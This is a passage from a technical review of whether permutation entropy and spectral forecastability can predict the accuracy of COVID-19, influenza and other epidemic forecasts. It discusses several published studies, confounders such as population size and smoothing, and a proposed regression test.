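A 12-week window also makes a link between PE and forecast error hard to interpret, because PE jumps when the window passes over a peak. Forecasters tend to do worst when an epidemic changes quickly or turns. PE could therefore be correlated with error just because both rise around turning points, which are already visible in the counts.

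### A different score for hospital admissions

White and León asked whether some places and seasons are harder to forecast than others, using a score that Goerg proposed in 2013 and called forecastability. It treats a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The spectral density, f, gives the share of the series' variance at each frequency ω. Spectral forecastability is one minus the entropy of these shares:

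Ω = 1 − [−∫ f(ω) log f(ω) dω] / log(2π)

where the integral runs from −π to π. White noise has equal variance at every frequency and scores 0%. A single sine wave has all its variance at one frequency and scores 100%. White and León give daily stock returns as an example of a score near 1% and monthly temperatures as an example above 50%.

Like the predictability score, Ω is 1 minus a normalised entropy and does not change when every value is multiplied by the same number. But the two can rank the same series very differently. The table gives both measures for some of the artificial series from the comparison with autocorrelation. White and León used differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous one, so the last column gives Ω for the changes.

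| Series | 1 − PE at d = 3 | Ω | Ω after differencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Keeps half of the last deviation | 1% | 16% | 6% |
| Keeps 90% of it | 3% | 90% | 1% |
| Reverses 70% of it | 3% | 37% | 56% |
| Random walk | 3% | not defined | 0% |

Without differencing, Ω responds strongly to autocorrelation, which PE mostly misses. After differencing, Ω measures how regular the changes are. A series that keeps 90% of its deviation from the mean at each step is easy to forecast, but its changes look almost random, so differencing lowers its Ω from 90% to 1%. Evidence linking Ω to accurate forecasts therefore can't simply be applied to PE.

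White and León compared Ω with forecast errors for COVID-19 and influenza hospital admissions, in US states and nationally, during the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. For each place, disease and season, they computed one Ω from the whole season and averaged the log-scale errors of the archived forecasts. The hub ensemble takes the median of all submitted forecasts at each quantile. The baseline repeats last week's admissions and sets its intervals from past weekly changes.

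The table gives the slope of each error measure against Ω, multiplied by 100. A slope of −0.86 means the error was about 0.86% lower for each extra percentage point of Ω. Relative WIS compares the ensemble with the baseline, and a value of 1 means they scored equally. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

| Disease and season | Baseline, absolute error | Ensemble, absolute error | Baseline WIS | Ensemble WIS | Ensemble relative WIS |
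|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2022–23 | −1.01* | −0.86* | −0.06 | −0.63* | −1.15* |
| COVID-19, 2023–24 | −0.59* | −0.46* | −0.37* | −0.42* | −0.49* |
| Influenza, 2022–23 | −0.43 | −0.64 | +0.52* | −0.17 | −1.01* |
| Influenza, 2023–24 | −0.49* | −0.69* | −0.02 | −0.42* | −1.04* |

The ensemble's errors were lower where Ω was higher, although for influenza in 2022–23 neither slope was significant. For COVID-19 in 2022–23, Ω ranged from 10% in Idaho to 30% for the whole country, and the ensemble's WIS fell from about 26% to 14% over that range.

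White and León write that the baseline's performance showed no such relationship, and conclude that the gains came from the ensemble. That fits most of the WIS results but not the absolute errors, where three of the baseline's four slopes were significant. For COVID-19, the baseline's slopes were steeper than the ensemble's. Repeating last week's number gave better forecasts in places with a high Ω, as expected if those places have less noise.

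Relative scores also need careful interpretation. In the 2022–23 influenza season, the ensemble's WIS barely changed as Ω rose, while the baseline's got worse, so the ensemble's relative score improved. A high Ω may mean a smooth season with one sharp peak, in which repeating last week's number gives large errors during both the rise and the fall. PE would have the same problem, because long runs of growth lower it and also make the baseline's forecasts worse.

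### Population as a rival explanation

Both Ω and forecast accuracy rose with population. Taking logarithms gives small and large states equal weight in the results, but the small states still have more relative noise. The regressions in the table use Ω as the only predictor, so they cannot separate the effect of Ω from the effect of population.

White and León think larger counts may raise Ω by reducing the relative effect of noise. The percentage of emergency department visits due to COVID-19 or influenza adjusts for the volume of reporting, and in their data on this percentage, the link between Ω and population was weaker and less consistent.

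Ω also depends on how the data were prepared. White and León used weekly totals that they updated every day, and Ω rose as they summed over more days. With one total per week, Ω was lower, and its link with population was significant in only one of the four combinations of disease and season. By the formula, pure daily noise has an Ω of 17% after the same seven-day sums and differencing. Ω in the smallest places levelled off at about 10%, below the value for noise, so the data there may contain no usable signal, though estimates from a single season can differ from the exact value.

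Several of these problems carry over to PE. Small counts raise PE and smoothing lowers it, so a comparison of states would probably find that low PE goes with small errors for reasons that have little to do with how the disease spreads. Ω was also calculated from data for the whole season, including weeks that the forecasters had yet to see, so its value in May could not have helped them forecast the previous December.

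### Wastewater in Virginia

Adiga and colleagues built PE into EpiFlow, a working system that forecasts COVID-19 admissions in Virginia and its five health regions. EpiFlow uses PE to choose how many past weeks to train on and to judge the wastewater signal.

They compared three kinds of model. ARIMA used only past admissions, ARIMAX added wastewater data, and a vector autoregression (VAR) forecast admissions and wastewater together from the previous two weeks of both. The table gives the coverage of each model's 95% intervals four weeks ahead, with smoothed wastewater data for ARIMAX and VAR.

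| Phase of the epidemic | Forecasts | ARIMA | ARIMAX | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 167 | 43.1% | 43.7% | 65.9% |
| Decline | 225 | 56.0% | 43.1% | 72.9% |
| Plateau | 28 | 64.3% | 32.1% | 82.1% |

During surges, the VAR's intervals contained 65.9% of outcomes, compared with 43.1% for ARIMA's. Even so, about a third of outcomes fell outside the VAR's intervals, when only one in 20 should have. The plateau results come from only 28 forecasts.

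The VAR's gain over ARIMA does not show that PE helped, because Adiga and colleagues added wastewater data, smoothed it and changed the type of model all at once. ARIMAX used the same smoothed wastewater data but did no better than ARIMA in surges and worse in the other phases, so the type of model must account for part of the gain. Adiga and colleagues also found that models with smoothed wastewater data generally had lower WIS than those with the raw signal. Smoothing raises the predictability score of any series, so it can improve both the score and the forecast even if the score is not a useful guide.

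### Entropy and forecast scores in the same dataset

Members of the same Virginia group have since built a dataset that could support a much larger test. In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) divided more than a century of disease records into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases. They computed PE for each outbreak with d = 3 and τ = 1, and tested 11 forecasting models, from ARIMA to several kinds of neural network. Most outbreaks had a high PE. Hospital admissions for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) had a lower PE, which they took as a hint that RSV admissions may be more predictable. They did not relate PE to the forecast errors.

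A simple comparison of permutation entropy (PE) and forecast scores across diseases would be misleading. Each weighted interval score (WIS) is divided by the observed count, so forecasting five cases when one occurs is penalized as much as forecasting 5,000 when 1,000 occur. Diseases with few cases are therefore likely to get poor scores, and small counts also raise PE. All the models did worst on polio and smallpox, and better on influenza admissions and flu-like illness. A correlation between PE and forecast error across diseases could come mostly from the size of the counts.

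Filling in missing weeks can lower PE. *IDOBE* fills gaps in the older records with straight lines between the known values, so a long enough gap becomes an unbroken rise or fall that nobody observed.

Other work ranks places by predictability without scoring any real forecasts. Bozzuto and Ives (2023), in *Differences in COVID-19 cyclicity and predictability among U.S. counties and states*, objected that entropy gives health officials too little concrete information. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly growth rate of COVID-19 deaths from May 2020 to February 2021, in 48 states, Washington, D.C., and the 100 largest counties. From each model they calculated how uncertain a forecast becomes as its horizon grows:

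highest possible R² at horizon t = 1 − V(t)/V∞

Here R² is the share of variation a forecast explains, V(t) is the variance of the forecast error and V∞ is the long-run variance of the growth rate. When the two variances are equal, a forecast is no better than a random guess from the usual range of values. Bozzuto and Ives called the growth rate unpredictable once R² fell below 0.25.

Half the counties reached that point within nine weeks and half the states within eight. These are optimistic limits, since the models used the full record in hindsight. Actual forecasts of influenza and COVID-19 have rarely been useful beyond about four weeks. Unlike PE, the method has the advantage that its result is in weeks, which is what a hospital planner needs.

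They also found that places with a higher R0 in the first wave were less predictable later. They attribute this to severe early outbreaks leading people to take strong and lasting precautions, which damped the later waves and made them less regular. Scarpino and Petri had linked a higher R0 to scores that fall more slowly. The two findings do not strictly conflict, since one concerns differences between places with the same disease and the other concerns differences between diseases. But a high R0 does not make an epidemic more predictable in every setting.

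### What forecasters could use PE for

#### Choosing how much history to train on

EpiFlow computes the average predictability score for many window lengths and uses a statistical test to find the shortest one beyond which the average no longer changes significantly. This length was 10 to 16 weeks, depending on the place and week. But average scores level off for pure noise too, so the method would recommend a window even for a series with no pattern to learn. More data also make smaller differences significant, which can lengthen the recommended window even if the disease behaves the same way.

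Adiga and colleagues do not report how forecasts from other window lengths would have scored, so the benefit of this choice is unknown. A 12-week window also leaves the VAR only ten usable weeks from which to estimate five coefficients for admissions. The model's intervals reflect its fitting errors but not the uncertainty in those coefficients, which may be one reason their coverage was so low.

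#### Choosing a signal

Wastewater had a consistently lower predictability score than admissions, but it improved the forecasts. Keeping only the signal with the higher score would have excluded it. PE describes each series separately, so it cannot measure how much one helps predict the other. EpiFlow found wastewater's value with a Granger causality test, which checks whether the past of one series helps predict another beyond what that series' own past can do. In surges, wastewater mostly led admissions by one to two weeks. The VAR still beat ARIMA when Adiga and colleagues simulated wastewater reports that arrived one or two weeks late.

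#### Warning of a change

*Stochastic dengue outbreak modeling and study using nonlinear analytical techniques* (2026) computes PE in sliding windows to track how complexity changes during each dengue outbreak. It sets the delay separately for each outbreak year, but a health department would need a rule for choosing the delay that it could apply before the year was over.

A warning must also come before the change is obvious. Suppose cases have risen for ten weeks and then fall. In a ten-week window, PE goes from 0 to 0.21 in the week of the first fall, when the new pattern enters the window. Anyone comparing that week's count with the previous one would see the turn that same week. To show that PE is useful as an alarm, researchers would need to measure how early it gives warnings and how often it is wrong, and compare it with simple rules such as giving a warning after two falls in a row.

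#### Comparing seasons fairly

White and León suggest adjusting forecast scores for how difficult each season was to forecast, with Ω or a similar measure as one of the predictors. This would help show whether a model had improved or the season was just easier. But in their own data, which cover two decades of influenza in California, differences in peak admissions accounted for 81% of the variation in Ω, and the most severe season had the highest Ω. Earlier studies had found that severe seasons may be harder to forecast. If so, the adjustment would treat the hardest seasons as the easiest. PE may not share this problem, but nobody has checked whether it tracks the difficulty of a season any better.

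### A test that would settle the question

Most of the material already exists. The hubs keep the forecasts that teams submitted, and researchers would also need the counts as agencies had published them on each date. A good test would go through the following steps:

1. Fix the settings before looking at any errors. One choice is d = 3, τ = 1 and a trailing window of 52 weeks, with 26 weeks and d = 4 as checks.
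2. For each state and forecast date, compute PE and WPE from the counts that forecasters could see that day. Compute the average count, the autocorrelation and the latest growth rate from the same data.
3. Score every forecast with the WIS on the log scale, separately for each horizon.
4. Estimate how PE relates to the score after allowing for the other factors.
5. Use the result to predict which forecasts will be poor in a later season, with and without PE.

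For the fourth step, a suitable regression is

log WIS = state + date + a × log(average count) + b × autocorrelation + c × growth rate + β × PE

The state term removes lasting differences, such as those between Wyoming and California. The date term removes whatever affects all states at once, such as a new variant. β measures whether forecasts for a state get worse when its PE is higher than usual. The regression also has to include the average count because recording fewer cases raises PE, as Abeliuk and colleagues found when they deleted cases at random.

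If β is clearly positive and PE improves the predictions for the later season, forecasters have good reason to compute it. If β falls to about zero when the average count is added to the regression, PE was an indirect measure of case numbers. If a link appears only without the state term, forecasters can use PE to help rank states by difficulty, but not to tell whether next week's forecast will be poor.

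Fifty states over three seasons of 30 weeks give 4,500 forecast dates, but these are not independent, because successive windows overlap almost entirely and neighbouring states often share an epidemic. The margin of error should come from resampling whole seasons or groups of states, and with only three seasons it may be wide. Shorter windows would let PE vary more but would make it depend more on the phase of the wave.

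Some of the proposed uses need their own experiments. To test PE as a guide to training windows, researchers could compare one model's forecasts using windows chosen by PE, a fixed window, and whichever window had forecast best so far. To test smoothing, they could give the same VAR the raw wastewater signal, the smoothed signal, and a shuffled signal smoothed in the same way. Smoothing would raise the shuffled signal's predictability score, but that signal would contain no information about admissions. If forecasts improved only with the real signal, the improvement would come from what the wastewater measures, not from a higher score.

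*IDOBE* could extend the test to older diseases and to new outbreaks with little history. Its models start forecasting after eight weeks of data, which contain only six patterns at d = 3. In a window that short, even white noise has an average predictability score of about 0.23, so PE would be least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when officials have little other information.
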